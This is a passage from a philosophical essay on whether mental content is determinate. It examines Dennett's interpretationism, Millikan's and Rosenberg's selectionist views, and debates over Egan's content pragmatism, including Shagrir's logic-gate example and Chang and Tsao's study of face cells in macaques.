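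Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, agrees with much of this but thinks the vending machine is a poor model. What counts as an error for the machine depends on its owners' current wishes, whereas an animal's evolutionary history concerns its origins, which moving to another country cannot change. The machine's behaviour is also so simple that we can deny that it makes errors without denying that more complicated creatures do. And it pursues no goal, since it does nothing to get coins. If its goal were to get rid of drinks, either kind of coin would serve equally well. These objections show that the two-bitser does not establish anything about people, so Dennett needs cases in which human thoughts themselves seem indeterminate.

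His best example is a variation on Hilary Putnam's thought experiments about the meanings of words. A tribe uses the word "glug" for an invisible, explosive gas in its marshes, and all the gas its members have encountered so far is methane. A visitor then shows them some acetylene, which is also a gaseous hydrocarbon, and they call it "glug". If "glug" means methane, they have made a mistake, but if it means gaseous hydrocarbon, they have not. Methane and gaseous hydrocarbons are both natural kinds, so appealing to natural kinds does not settle which meaning is correct. The tribe knows no chemistry, so its members' past behaviour and present dispositions do not settle it either. If they learn some chemistry, they will have to decide what to mean by the word from then on. Dennett says that nobody can tell which they mean now because "there is nothing to tell".

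Dennett's argument can be set out as follows.

1. The candidate contents go together in all the circumstances that bear on the question.
2. No physical, historical or functional fact favours one candidate over the others.
3. Content has no source other than facts of these kinds.
4. So there is no right answer about which candidate is the content.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the argument has to be made separately for each set of candidates. It might succeed for *methane* and *gaseous hydrocarbon* but fail for *cat* and *cat-like pattern on the retina*.

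### Candidates that come apart

The cat and the retinal pattern do not always occur together, since a rat can produce the pattern on a dark night. But an interpreter can still make both contents fit the same behaviour by adjusting the other beliefs she attributes. Suppose a woman sees a cat-like shape at dusk and reaches out to stroke it. We could say that S represents a cat, or that S represents the retinal pattern and the woman believes such patterns come from cats. Either way, we would predict that she will reach out. If she touches a rat and pulls her hand back, then on the first interpretation she has discovered that S was wrong, and on the second she has discovered an exception to her belief about patterns.

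But the two interpretations are not equally good, because the second attributes an extra belief to the woman, one about retinas, which most people who stroke cats never think about. Attributing this belief to a dog would be even harder to justify.

Bennett offers a more systematic way to use behaviour to choose among contents. Suppose an animal usually catches flies but sometimes catches a bit of bark that the wind blows past it. It might always think it is catching a fly, always think it is catching a fly or a piece of bark, or always think it is catching something small and dark. These episodes fit all three hypotheses, but the animal's other behaviour may not. If it catches flies in several other ways and ignores every other chance to eat bark, this is evidence that its goal is to eat flies and that it was mistaken when it caught the bark.

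He also thinks that we are entitled to use words like "thinks" and "wants" only if they unify cases that would otherwise have nothing in common. An aquatic animal might wave its tentacles toward its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. In a sense it does this to get food, but we can describe all the cases in terms of the chemical, so it would be wrong to say that it thinks about food. Another animal might find food by smell on one occasion and by sound on another, and get it by running, swimming, climbing or killing. These cases share no single kind of stimulus, so we can unify them only by saying that food was available and the animal did something that would get it.

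Bennett's condition gives us a reason to prefer distal content, whatever we want to explain. If a purr or the feel of fur can cause S as well as the sight of a cat, then the occasions when S occurs have the cat in common but no single retinal pattern. If only one pattern causes S, we can describe all these occasions in terms of that pattern, and we have less reason to say that S represents a cat. The condition therefore favours distal content more strongly for flexible creatures than for simple detectors. It would not help us decide whether S represents rabbits or undetached rabbit parts, because no circumstance could contain a rabbit without its undetached parts.

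The visitor's acetylene does not settle what "glug" means either. Acetylene is a gaseous hydrocarbon but not methane, so it distinguishes the two possible meanings. But we learn only that the tribe calls acetylene "glug", and we wanted to know whether that is a mistake. Bennett accepts that there is some indeterminacy of this kind. He calls Dennett's case for it "unanswerable" and agrees that if no evidence could settle which of two things an animal believes, we should not say that one of them is right.

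### What selection history can settle

Dennett thinks we can say what a part of an organism is for only by asking why natural selection favoured it, but that the answer is itself an interpretation, and sometimes more than one interpretation is good. He takes one example from the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg. Many animals, from fish to human beings, have special circuits that respond to patterns with a vertical axis of symmetry. The cautious interpretation is that such a circuit signals symmetry on the retina. But Braitenberg suggested that, before there were buildings, almost the only things that looked symmetrical in this way were other animals facing the viewer. On this interpretation the circuit signals something like *someone is looking at you*, which is useful because the other animal may be a predator, a rival or a mate. Dennett thinks the second interpretation explains the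 point of the circuit, but that there is no principled answer about exactly what the circuit signals beyond what its function supports.

Dretske looked for a more definite answer in the history of the individual. He proposed that an inner state acquires a definite function while an organism learns to use it, and that the state can misrepresent once the learning is over. Fodor objected that any line marking the end of the learning period would be arbitrary, and Dennett agreed. Dennett added that learning has no special advantage, because if it could give a state a definite meaning, natural selection could do the same for innate states over the history of a species.

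In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan defends the appeal to a creature's history against Dennett. Dennett says we can predict what a creature will do by assuming it is rational, which he calls taking the intentional stance. Millikan argues that this assumption is reasonable only if something has designed the creature to be rational. Her example is a scrap of paper with marks that look like the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm. We could expect the rest of the paper to match the rest of Stockholm only if we thought someone had made it as a map. Similarly, a little rational behaviour is a reason to expect more only if selection or learning has shaped the creature to behave that way.

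For Millikan, the history of selection consists of events and their causes, so it is definite without an interpreter. She writes, "Indeterminate evidence for history is not indeterminate history." Biologists may never find out why Stegosaurus had plates on its back, but this would not show that there was no reason. She also argues that the kind of indeterminacy Quine described cannot arise here. An interpreter can compensate for a change in one of a person's beliefs by changing others, as in the example of the woman at dusk, because the beliefs are connected by inference. Natural selection has no beliefs and makes no inferences, so there is no network of beliefs to adjust.

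Millikan allows that history leaves some contents indefinite, but she thinks these exceptions are local. Selection may favour a trait for two functions that conflict. The peacock's tail, for example, seems to be a compromise between flying and attracting mates, and a state in the brain might similarly be a compromise between carrying two slightly different kinds of information. Content can also become equivocal in unusual conditions. Someone who looks through a stereoscope sees a single picture, but there is no answer to whether it is the picture in front of the left eye or the right. And sometimes content is vague. It may be unclear whether the presence of a fly, of food for a frog or of certain proteins explains why flicking the tongue helped frogs survive, because it is unclear how abstractly to describe the cause.

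She argues that history does rule out the view that the frog's state represents a shadow crossing the retina, because such a shadow is not part of the process that leads from a flick of the tongue to the next generation of frogs. The same reasoning applies to Dennett's symmetry detector. Selection favoured the circuit because of the animals that faced fish and ate them, not because of the symmetrical patterns on the retina. This leaves it vague whether the circuit signals a predator or, more generally, an animal looking toward the fish, but both contents are distal.

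Millikan's reply therefore works better against proximal content than against the glug example. The methane in the marshes explains why the tribe needed a word for the gas, but methane is also a gaseous hydrocarbon, and Millikan admits that history may not determine how general a description should be. Her argument also assumes that content depends on what made behaviour succeed. Neander, who ties content to the stimuli cells respond to, could accept the same history and still assign the toad's state a less distant content than *food*.

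### Rosenberg's stronger conclusion

Dennett is not entirely clear about how much indeterminacy there is. Millikan points out that in the main text of a 1990 paper Dennett reports Quine's view that there *may* be no deeper facts about meaning, but in a footnote to the same sentence he says that he himself has argued at length that there *are* none. The philosopher of biology Alex Rosenberg is more definite, arguing in a 2013 article that indeterminacy is the normal condition of mental states.

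Rosenberg starts from the claim that physics allows no real purposes in nature. If so, only natural selection, together with learning, which works in a similar way, could produce creatures that seem to act for purposes. A naturalistic theory of content must therefore explain content by selection. But Rosenberg thinks selection only eliminates what does badly and never picks out a trait for its merits. If no frog has ever encountered a BB pellet, a circuit that makes frogs snap at flies will survive whether we say its content is *fly* or *fly or BB pellet*. This is the disjunction problem, which Fodor had used to attack theories that base content on selection. Rosenberg agrees with Fodor that these theories cannot solve the problem, but he concludes that they are still the right kind of theory and that there is no determinate content for them to explain.

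He compares this with Einstein's complaint that quantum mechanics implied "spooky action at a distance". Einstein meant this as an objection, but the strange consequence turned out to be true. Rosenberg would treat human thoughts the same way. He denies that neural states have specific, determinate statements as their contents, and accepts that language must therefore be less determinate than it seems.

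Rosenberg's own account of selection gives us some reason to resist this conclusion. He discusses hemoglobin, which carries oxygen and happens to be red. He says selection would have eliminated it if it had carried oxygen badly, but not just for failing to be red. Similarly, frogs whose state failed to coincide with food would have starved, whereas frogs whose state coincided with food that happened to be pale would have done well. So selection can distinguish food from small dark things even if it only eliminates.

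The difficulty with BB pellets remains, because there were none for selection to act on. But for the same reason, BB pellets had no part in keeping frogs alive, so Shea, who asks what made a behaviour successful, can leave them out of the content. Rosenberg would have to show that this appeal to explanation brings in purposes that physics does not allow. His conclusion also implies that neither he nor his readers have a fully determinate thought about what he is claiming. This makes it hard to say exactly what someone who accepts his thesis believes, though it doesn't show that the thesis is false.

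### Whether content has another source

Even if the physical, historical and functional facts favour no candidate, something else could still determine the right answer. Quine ruled this out on general grounds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his view with the example of temperature. Once we know the average kinetic energy of a gas's molecules, there is nothing more to know about its temperature. Quine thought that either the physical facts determine the facts about a subject in this way or there are no facts about it. Since the physical facts about a speaker do not determine a unique translation, there is no fact about which translation is right.

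Believers in original intentionality do not accept this for thoughts. Dennett counts Fodor, John Searle, Dretske, Burge and Saul Kripke among them, though they disagree about much else. Kripke's version appeals to what people know about themselves. A hypothetical rule, "quus", gives the same results as addition for every sum a person has ever worked out but different results for some larger numbers. Nothing she has done shows that she was adding rather than following this rule. Yet Kripke, who found the puzzle in Wittgenstein, expresses sympathy with the reply that she knows directly that she means *plus*.

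Dennett (1990), in *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, replies that looking further inside a person need not settle what they meant. Even if people store their intentions in the brain as sentences of an inner language, those sentences would themselves need interpretation. Reading one would sometimes tell us what a person meant by an ambiguous remark, but sometimes it would leave us no better off. Dennett once had to umpire a close play at first base. He jerked his thumb up, the signal for "out", while shouting "Safe!", and when the players asked which he had meant, he could not say. He went by the word, because he was more practised at speaking than at signalling, and he says that anyone else could have made the same judgment. If a brain scan had found both intentions, the question of which he had meant would have come up again.

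The umpire example shows that people do not always know what they mean, but not that Kripke's adder is unsure about *plus*, since she has no conflicting evidence and feels no doubt. Dennett argues more generally that if selection designed us, our intentionality is derived and so potentially as indeterminate as the two-bitser's. Bennett says he does not see why this follows. Someone with original intentionality could still have vague thoughts, and a thing's purpose can be clear even if it comes from something else.

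Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, questions whether natural selection can make human intentionality derived. Dennett compares selection to a programmer, whose design explains why a computer has the states it has, so selection would have to explain why people have the traits they have. The philosopher Elliott Sober denies that it can. Suppose that an organism has a useful trait that first appeared in its mother through a mutation, and that its uncle died because he lacked it. The mutation and inheritance explain why the organism has the trait, and the uncle's death does not. Nanay notes that several philosophers reject Sober's argument, and that Dennett's comparison works only if they are right. He also objects to the structure of Dennett's explanation, and thinks this objection would stand even if Sober were wrong. He concludes that Dennett has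 misunderstood how natural selection works.

These criticisms weaken Dennett's case for saying that our intentionality is derived, but the claim that content has no further source rests instead on the naturalistic constraint, which Fodor, Dretske and Millikan also accept. A philosopher who rejects the claim has to say what the further source is and how it could affect a brain. Insisting that people know what they mean does not explain this. So philosophers who accept the constraint do better to argue, as Millikan does, that the ordinary facts determine more about content than Dennett thinks.

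### What a tie leaves settled

Even when no fact decides between two contents, other contents can still be ruled out. Dennett rejects most interpretations of artifacts outright. He says that the Antikythera mechanism, a set of bronze gears from an ancient Greek shipwreck, was almost certainly a planetarium, because calculations show that its wheels would have modelled the motions of the planets accurately. Likewise, if a tool would have been bad at pitting cherries, that counts against its being a cherry-pitter. Elsewhere he compares uncertain cases of belief with the question of whether herring gulls and lesser black-backed gulls are different species. Biologists may see no need to settle that question, but they are still sure that a gull is not a duck.

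Bennett thinks Dennett's talk of a "stance" makes him sound more permissive than he is. The word suggests that we are free to adopt the stance or not toward anything at all, but Dennett also holds that there is a fact about whether a creature's behaviour has the right kind of pattern.

Many mistakes are also still definite when contents are tied. Some uses of "glug", for example, are wrong on both interpretations, and others are right on both.

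| What the speaker calls "glug" | If it means *methane* | If it means *gaseous hydrocarbon* | Is it a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methane | Accurate | Accurate | No |
| Acetylene | Error | Accurate | No right answer, on Dennett's view |
| Air bubbling up through the marsh | Error | Error | Yes |

Dennett can therefore answer the objection that a state without a determinate content cannot misrepresent anything. If several candidate contents survive, the state is mistaken whenever it is false on all of them. Suppose that *cat* and *cat-like pattern on the retina* were tied as contents of S. If an electrode caused S in someone whose eyes were closed, S would be mistaken on either reading. The only indeterminate case would be the rat on the dark night. This would still be a serious loss, because people ordinarily call such cases mistakes. It is also a reason to ask whether the two contents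 are really tied before giving up the ordinary verdict.

Egan would avoid the tie by asking what the theorist is trying to explain. If the theorist wants to know why the woman reached out her hand, then S represents a cat and the rat produced an error. Dennett could agree that this is the most convenient description. But for him, convenience does not make one of two equally good interpretations the correct one. Neither philosopher thinks there is a fact about S's content independent of all interpretation. They differ over whether an answer that is correct relative to a purpose is enough to settle what S represents.

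### Whether there has to be a vehicle

Egan and Dennett disagree more sharply about the states that have content. Egan thinks that only the contents depend on the theorist's purposes, and that a theorist who describes a vehicle the brain does not contain is wrong.

For Dennett, a belief need not correspond to any particular structure. Millikan explains that taking the intentional stance toward a creature means making a claim about patterns in its behaviour, without committing to any mechanism inside. One creature might produce the pattern by looking up its responses in a huge table, and another by manipulating sentences in an inner language. She mentions Dennett's example of a chess program that always brings its queen out early. It may be right to say that the program thinks it should do this, even if its code contains no such instruction. The content describes how the whole program plays,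 and no separate state has that content.

Dennett thinks that what is inside a believer matters. He says that a brain full of jelly or sawdust could not sustain beliefs, and he assigns contents to parts of the brain by the same principles he applies to whole people. Bennett thinks the debate tends to confuse two separate questions. Someone may hold that it is a plain fact that a person believes there is a cat on the wall, and still doubt that any item in her head is that belief.

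The difference would matter if neuroscientists discovered that S did not exist, because what had seemed to be one state was a varying mixture of processes with no common role. Egan would have to withdraw the claim that S represents a cat, since there would be no vehicle to interpret. Dennett could still say that the woman thought there was a cat on the wall, as long as she reached out to stroke it and was surprised to touch a rat.

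## Objections to letting the theorist choose

Egan holds that whether the brain state S exists is a matter of fact, while what S represents depends partly on what the theorist wants to explain. Most objections to her view are objections to this division. They overlap, and replying to one can make another harder to answer.

### Whether content pragmatism is a position of its own

Neander's 2015 online conference paper, *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist*, starts from the question of original intentionality, which is how anything can come to be about something without borrowing its content from someone else's thoughts. Dualists answer that intentionality is a basic feature of the universe that nothing explains. Eliminativists answer that it does not exist and that scientists should learn to do without it. Naturalists hold that it exists and derives from facts that are not themselves about anything,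 though naturalists may not yet know how. The content pragmatist, as Neander describes her, rejects all three. She thinks that content is not real, that ascribing it nevertheless helps to explain cognition, and that the theorist's aims determine which ascription is appropriate. Neander suspects that this position, when pressed, turns into one of the other three.

Two of the collapses depend on whether the pragmatist expects ascribing content to help explain cognition in the long run. If she doesn't, she is an eliminativist who is willing to keep ascribing content for now. If she does, she has to say how something unreal could go on explaining things indefinitely. Some pragmatists would reply that being real just is being useful to posit in the long run. But by that standard content would be as real as electrons, and Egan wants vehicles to be real in a way that contents are not.

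The pragmatist may answer that content is unreal because it varies with the theorist's aims. Neander thinks that much of this variation is irrelevant, and uses the toad's prey-catching cells to explain why. An ecologist needs the concept of prey to write about the toad's prey, but the toad does not need it. A biologist can explain how toads get enough to eat by saying that they recognize a certain look that edible animals around them often have, without claiming that toads represent anything as food. If only explanations of cognitive capacities bear on content, two of the three projects that Egan matched with contents for the frog are irrelevant.

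Someone might be interested in several cognitive capacities, but Neander argues that this adds to the content without producing rival contents. The toad's cells help it recognize and locate the worm-like thing, and they also prompt it to turn. Their activity may therefore represent that something worm-like is moving at a certain place, and also instruct the toad to turn toward that place. The activity can represent correctly what is there but misrepresent its location.

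This leaves differences of method. A theorist who explains behaviour by giving the animal's reasons might assign the content *food*, while one who studies how the brain extracts information from light would assign *worm-like*. Neander prefers the second method. Even if both turned out to be equally good, she would conclude that the state really has one content relative to the first and another relative to the second, which is close to what Cummins says about targets. (In the discussion of her paper she suggests that Cummins may be a pragmatist about error himself. On his 1996 account functions fix targets, and she says he gives a pragmatic account of functions.)

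Neander's argument is less effective against the choice between proximal and distal content, because both candidates can belong to the explanation of a single capacity. A vision scientist might say that a zero-crossing represents a discontinuity in the image or something in the scene. If a speck floating in the eye causes the zero-crossing, only the first content is accurate. Neander could combine the two, so that the state is right about the image and wrong about the scene, but she would then have to defend a richer content than either one theorists propose.

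Coelho Mollo (2017), in *Content Pragmatism Defended*, tries to show that pragmatism is coherent, without claiming that it is true. Against the charge of eliminativism, he argues that the gloss is permanent. Cognitive scientists set out to explain how organisms succeed at tasks that people describe in terms of the surrounding world, such as finding the way home. However much scientists learn about computations, they will still need to connect those computations with the tasks. Egan was more cautious in the discussion of Neander's paper, where she wrote that content ascription will remain essential as long as we see ourselves as rational creatures who solve problems and occasionally make mistakes. Her 2025 book concedes to eliminativists that if our capacities are to have a naturalistic explanation, representation and content "will eventually drop out of the account", a passage the philosopher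 of science Chirimuuta quotes in *A “Left Sellarsian” Response to a “Right Sellarsian” Proposal*. Egan means that they will drop out of the theory and stay in the gloss. She therefore differs from an eliminativist in expecting people to go on describing themselves as knowers who can go wrong, and that expectation seems safe.

The objection about naturalism is harder to answer. Coelho Mollo agrees with Neander that realism is compatible with a variety of ascriptions, since a realist can say that only one is true. The pragmatist must add that there is no fact about what a state represents beyond the practice of ascribing contents to it. Coelho Mollo agrees with the philosopher William Ramsey that thought experiments about moving a mechanism to another organism, such as Egan's, do not establish this. The mechanism could have a fairly definite content in the organism where it evolved, whatever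 content it would have elsewhere. Pragmatists need cases in which theorists have heuristic reasons to assign different contents to the same states in the same kind of organism and environment. Coelho Mollo thinks it is an empirical question whether there are many such cases, and connects it with theories on which the brain reuses the same circuits for different tasks.

Coelho Mollo must also explain why he treats computation as real but content as merely useful. He answers that some forty years of attempts to explain content naturalistically have had little success, while recent accounts of what makes a physical system compute look more promising. Neander calls the first half of this answer the argument from despair. Coelho Mollo admits that pragmatism would lose most of its motivation if someone produced a naturalistic theory of content.

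Egan and Coelho Mollo thus avoid the collapse in opposite ways. Egan told Neander in 2015 that she was describing how cognitive scientists ascribe content, not proposing a theory of what content is, and that she was agnostic about whether anyone could naturalize it. Neander answered that she was no longer sure how far they disagreed. Coelho Mollo makes the stronger claim that there is no further fact, which makes pragmatism a distinct position but also makes it depend on the failure of its rivals. He was writing before Shea's 2018 book, which handles the frog better than he leads readers to expect. Content pragmatism is therefore coherent, but to show that it is preferable to naturalism, its defenders have to argue against each naturalistic theory in turn.

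### What gives the theorist's purpose its content

Neander's charge of dualism begins with the fact that a purpose is itself about something. A physiologist's purpose, for example, may be to explain how frogs feed rather than how recessions occur. Egan makes the content of the frog's state depend on such purposes, which leaves the question of what gives the purposes their content.

Suppose the physiologist's purposes get their content from the purposes of a second person who interprets the physiologist. We can then ask where the second person's purposes get their content. If the series of interpreters goes on forever or leads back to the physiologist, it is hard to see where any content comes from. If it ends with someone whose purposes have content without an interpreter, then there is original intentionality after all, and the pragmatist has relied on it without explaining it. Neander calls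 this a "whopping big worry" and thinks it is enough to defeat content pragmatism as an alternative to the three older views.

A pragmatist can stop the regress by applying her view only to the contents that cognitive scientists ascribe to brain states, so that people's aims may have their contents in some other way. Egan said in 2015 that her account was about cognitive science, and Coelho Mollo takes the same route. He acknowledges that this makes the content of brain states depend on the content of people's attitudes, and he does not explain the latter. It also reverses the usual order of explanation, since most philosophers hope to explain simple states first and then beliefs. Coelho Mollo proposes to combine pragmatism with an account of belief such as Dennett's, which does not require every belief to have one definite content.

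Egan's 2025 book makes this reply harder to use, because its third chapter extends her account to beliefs. According to Orlandi, Egan describes common-sense psychology, the everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they believe and want, as a social system that people both use and enforce on one another. She also thinks it is shallow, in that someone who says Ann believes it is raining makes no claim about how Ann's brain realizes the belief. In particular, contrary to Fodor, the speaker does not imply that Ann's brain contains anything like a sentence.

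On Egan's account, the speaker says that Ann has a certain "causal complex", which the words "that it is raining" specify. Egan extends her comparison with measurement to this case. A reading of 20°C locates a temperature on a scale, but nobody infers that temperature has all the properties of numbers. Similarly, the clause places Ann's belief among other beliefs to help us predict, explain and regulate behaviour, but the belief need not share the clause's grammar or stand in any special relation to rain.

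This suggests a reply to the regress, though Egan's critics do not discuss it. The physiologist's aim is also a causal complex, one that makes her choose certain experiments and words. It exists whether or not anyone describes it, so it can lead her to call the frog's state a representation of food before anyone has interpreted her, and no infinite series of interpreters is needed.

The reply works only if the causal complex determines which aim she has. In a passage that Chirimuuta quotes, Egan says that the sciences of the mind can characterize a sense in which a person's activity is directed at parts of the world, but that this directedness is not determinate content without a gloss. Directedness may still be enough to determine her aim. Someone who wants to know how frogs feed will probably look at what they swallow and digest, while someone who wants to know how frogs' eyes pick out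 small dark moving things will vary the size and speed of dots on a screen. An outsider could tell these aims apart without settling every question about what the physiologist means.

But a realist can use this answer against Egan. If causes and surroundings can make it true that the physiologist is studying feeding, perhaps they can also make it true that the frog's state is about food, or that S is about a cat. Egan could reply that a person's behaviour is much richer than a frog's and so narrows down her aims much further. However, this is a difference of degree, and it doesn't separate the physiologist's aims from S, which is also a person's state.

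Orlandi also objects that Egan needs to explain why a belief ascription picks out the right complex. Saying that Ann believes it is raining picks out the complex that makes her fetch an umbrella, and it would be strange if it picked out one that made her laugh uncontrollably. A realist can explain this by saying that Ann stands in a real relation to a representation of the rain, but Egan can't use that explanation. She also has to distinguish believing that it is raining from hoping that it is, since both ascriptions use the same clause.

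Orlandi adds that it is unclear what in everyday psychology would correspond to choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Egan does offer an example, which the 2025 *Review of Egan F. Deflating Mental Representation* quotes. Oscar lives on Earth, and his physical duplicate lives on a planet where a different liquid fills the rivers. We ascribe thoughts about water to Oscar and thoughts about the other liquid to his twin, yet Egan says that both ascriptions pick out the same underlying complex, just as 212°F and 100°C pick out the same temperature. The review objects that the two numbers stand for one property, while the two thoughts concern two chemical kinds. This misses Egan's point, because the temperature in her comparison corresponds to the state the twins share, not to the liquid.

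The comparison fails in another way, which matters more for proximal and distal content. A formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit (100 × 9/5 + 32 = 212), so a thermometer that is wrong in Celsius is wrong in Fahrenheit too. No such formula connects *cat* with *cat-like pattern on the retina*. On the dark night, S is wrong if its content is *cat* but right if its content is *cat-like pattern on the retina*. Measurement shows that we can use a scale without supposing that objects have a special relation to numbers, but not that choosing a content is as harmless as choosing a scale.

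Chirimuuta would stop the regress by taking people's aims as given. She draws on the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who distinguished the "manifest image", in which people think and act for reasons, from the "scientific image", in which things happen because of causes. She argues that an explanation must mention only causal relations to count as scientific. The absence of intentional relations from scientific explanations is therefore not a discovery, and it gives us no reason to think that everyday beliefs and aims are less real than neurons. Egan, in *Author's Reply to Mazviita Chirimuuta*, answers that "we don't have to choose" between the images. She says that her account respects both, and that she rejects a philosophical picture that mixes them.

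If Chirimuuta is right, the physiologist's aim has its content in the ordinary sense, and the regress ends with her. Neander would say that this leaves intentionality unexplained, as dualism does. Coelho Mollo thinks views that treat content as basic should not be called dualist, because they are compatible with materialism and physicists also posit fundamental entities without explaining them. Still, the regress shows that theorists' purposes cannot fully explain how anything comes to be about anything. It is a much weaker objection to Egan's account of how vision scientists assign contents, which needs only the ordinary fact that scientists have aims.

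### Real vehicles and chosen contents

Mace and Roskies argue that if contents depend on purposes, Egan cannot remain a realist about vehicles. Nothing in the brain marks off one pattern of activity as a vehicle, so experimenters look for a signal that correlates with some variable, such as the onset of a cue, a feature of the stimulus or a movement. They provisionally assume that the signal is a vehicle, that it represents that variable and that it undergoes some computation, and then revise all three assumptions together.

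Suppose that a cell fires ten times whether an animal sees a cat or a dog, but in a burst for cats and at regular intervals for dogs. An experimenter who only counts spikes will find nothing that represents cats. If she expects the cell to represent cats and keeps looking, she may find the difference in timing and conclude that the vehicle is a pattern of spikes rather than a number of spikes. Since experimenters use contents to find vehicles, Mace and Roskies think that moving contents out of the theory is "just a verbal maneuver". They predict that Egan's position will become either pragmatism about both vehicles and contents or realism about both.

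Egan, in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, agrees that experimenters need such variables, and adds that the relation between a vehicle and a variable belongs to the theory proper. But she calls the variables "objective determinants of content, not content itself". She says her critics leave out whether these determinants fix the content without help from the theorist's goals, which is the question that divides her from realists. She also accepts that provisional contents guide research, but says that helping a theorist find a vehicle does not make a content an essential property of that vehicle.

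Coelho Mollo had already made a similar reply to the philosopher William Bechtel. Bechtel argued that research on rats' place cells would make no sense unless researchers believed that the cells really represented places. Coelho Mollo answers that the capacity researchers want to explain, navigation, guides their search, and that a notion can be vital to discovery even if the finished theory doesn't claim that what it describes exists.

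Egan and Coelho Mollo are right about discovery. Astronomers found Neptune by looking for whatever was disturbing the orbit of Uranus, but a full description of Neptune need not mention Uranus. The more serious part of Mace and Roskies's objection is that the vehicles themselves may be indeterminate. If several ways of grouping neural activity were equally good, the theorist's interests would determine the vehicle as well as the content.

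Egan relies heavily on indeterminacy to argue that content is a gloss. Orlandi replies that our inability to say exactly what a toad's neurons represent does not show that they represent nothing, or that what they represent depends entirely on our interests. Heemskerk (2025) makes a related point in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*. Scientists can often model the same neurons with several mathematical functions, yet Egan does not conclude that the function is a gloss. If she accepts some indeterminacy about the function, a realist may ask her to accept it about content too.

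Egan needs a relevant difference between the two cases. An obvious candidate is that further facts about the mechanism determine which function it computes but not what its states represent. The logic gate Shagrir describes is a good test. Its output voltage is low only if both inputs are low.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | Reading high as 1 | Reading low as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |
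| High | Low | High | 1, 0 gives 1 | 0, 1 gives 0 |
| Low | High | High | 0, 1 gives 1 | 1, 0 gives 0 |
| Low | Low | Low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |

A gate that outputs a high voltage exactly when at least one input is high is an OR gate if high is read as 1, and an AND gate if low is read as 1. Shagrir imagines connecting such a gate to sensors on the left and right of a robot arm's grasping surface. If a high voltage signals pressure, OR explains how the arm moves, and if a low voltage signals pressure, AND explains it. He thinks the simplest account is that what the voltages represent determines which function the gate computes, and this would undermine Egan's realism about computation.

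Shagrir notes that some defenders of mechanistic accounts of computation would appeal instead to the gate's causal relations with what is connected to it, and others to facts about the environment. Either answer could help Egan, but the second conflicts with her claim that Marr's filter would compute the same function in any environment. If the wiring settles the function, she can keep both that claim and her realism. Her division is therefore stable as long as facts about a mechanism and its immediate connections settle its computation and leave its content open. Shagrir expects that one could extend his example to a whole system, wiring included, in which case those facts would not settle the computation.

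### Whether content explains anything

Egan holds that the theory proper is sufficient to explain a cognitive capacity, and that cognitive content is not part of it. It seems to follow that content contributes nothing to the explanation and that scientists could drop it. *Deflating deflationism about mental representation* draws a conclusion of this kind. It argues that anyone who treats talk of representation as convenient labelling has removed the main reason for positing representations, and so has reason to think, as enactivists such as Hutto and Myin do, that some forms of cognition have no content at all. Egan herself objects that content contributes nothing to explanation on the views of realists such as Shea.

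Egan can point to the uses of the gloss, above all connecting the theory with the capacity people wanted explained. Content is therefore useful on her view, but enactivists are right that the causal explanation is complete without it. Anyone who thinks content has a larger role has to show that it belongs to the theory proper.

Heemskerk accepts Egan's terms, on which content explains only if it belongs to the theory proper, and belongs there only if it meets two conditions. Scientists must use it to distinguish one type of state from another, so that a change in content would be a change in the system itself, and something other than a theorist's convenience must determine it. He argues that content meets both conditions in Le Chang and Doris Tsao's 2017 study of face recognition.

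Chang and Tsao recorded from single cells in regions of the macaque brain that respond to faces. They first marked landmarks by hand on 200 photographs of faces and used a statistical method, principal components analysis, to find the dimensions along which the landmarks varied most. The first dimension, for example, combined changes in the hairline, the width of the face and the height of the eyes. They kept 25 dimensions of shape and 25 of appearance, which includes the texture and hue of the skin, so 50 numbers described each face. Software then generated new faces by choosing the 50 numbers at random.

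Chang and Tsao averaged the faces that made a cell fire to find the cell's preferred direction among the 50 dimensions, which they call its axis. Each cell responded to about six dimensions on average. Its response to a face was roughly the dot product of the face's list and the cell's axis, which is the sum of the two lists' entries multiplied pair by pair. Cells in one area (ML/MF) mostly had axes for shape, and those in another (AM) mostly had axes for appearance. From the responses of about 200 cells, Chang and Tsao could accurately reconstruct the face a monkey had seen.

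In a small example with two dimensions of shape and two of appearance, the shape cell's axis is (1, 2, 0, 0) and the appearance cell's is (0, 0, 1, 2).

| Face (two shape values, two appearance values) | Response of the shape cell | Response of the appearance cell |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 3, −1) | 2 + 2 = 4 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| (2, 1, 0, 2), the same shape with different skin | 2 + 2 = 4 | 0 + 4 = 4 |

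Heemskerk argues that both kinds of cell compute the same function, the dot product, so Chang and Tsao must be distinguishing them by what they represent. He acknowledges that the axes contain different numbers, but replies that no mathematical principle determines those numbers, which come from the cells' responses to the shape or appearance of faces.

To show that content is determined by more than convenience, Heemskerk appeals to decoding, the recovery of information from neural activity. Critics within neuroscience have pointed out that researchers may decode more from a cell than the rest of the brain can, so he limits a state's content to what earlier stages can detect and later stages can decode. In his example, a neuron fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue, but the cells that receive its signals treat every rate above 50 as 50. An experimenter can tell the two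 colours apart from the neuron's activity, but the animal cannot, so the neuron does not represent the difference for the animal.

He also imagines that all faces become flat and each gives off its own sound, so the shape cells come to respond to sounds. Either the animal no longer recognizes faces or it recognizes them by a different strategy. In both cases, he says, the system itself has changed.

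The hypothesis that the macaque's brain decodes faces as the researchers did still needs testing, as Heemskerk acknowledges. He also allows that calling the cells representations of faces is merely a gloss, because "face", unlike "shape", has no precise technical meaning in the study.

Egan has a good reply to the argument about function. Taking the dot product with one axis is a different mathematical function from taking it with another. In the miniature example, the first face produces a 4 from one cell and a 1 from the other, which could not happen if both computed the same function of the whole list. Only the cells' responses reveal the axes, but only the retina's responses reveal the width of Marr's filter, and that does not make the width a content. As for the sounds, Egan could say that the calculation might stay the same while the numbers came to correlate with different things.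 Facts about these correlations belong to the ecological component, which she already includes in the theory proper.

She could also say about shape what she said to Mace and Roskies, that it is an experimental variable, not a content. The explanation Heemskerk describes does not depend on any condition under which the cells' states would be accurate. If an electrode made a shape cell fire with no face in view, Chang and Tsao's theory would predict what the rest of the brain did next, whether or not anyone counted the firing as an error.

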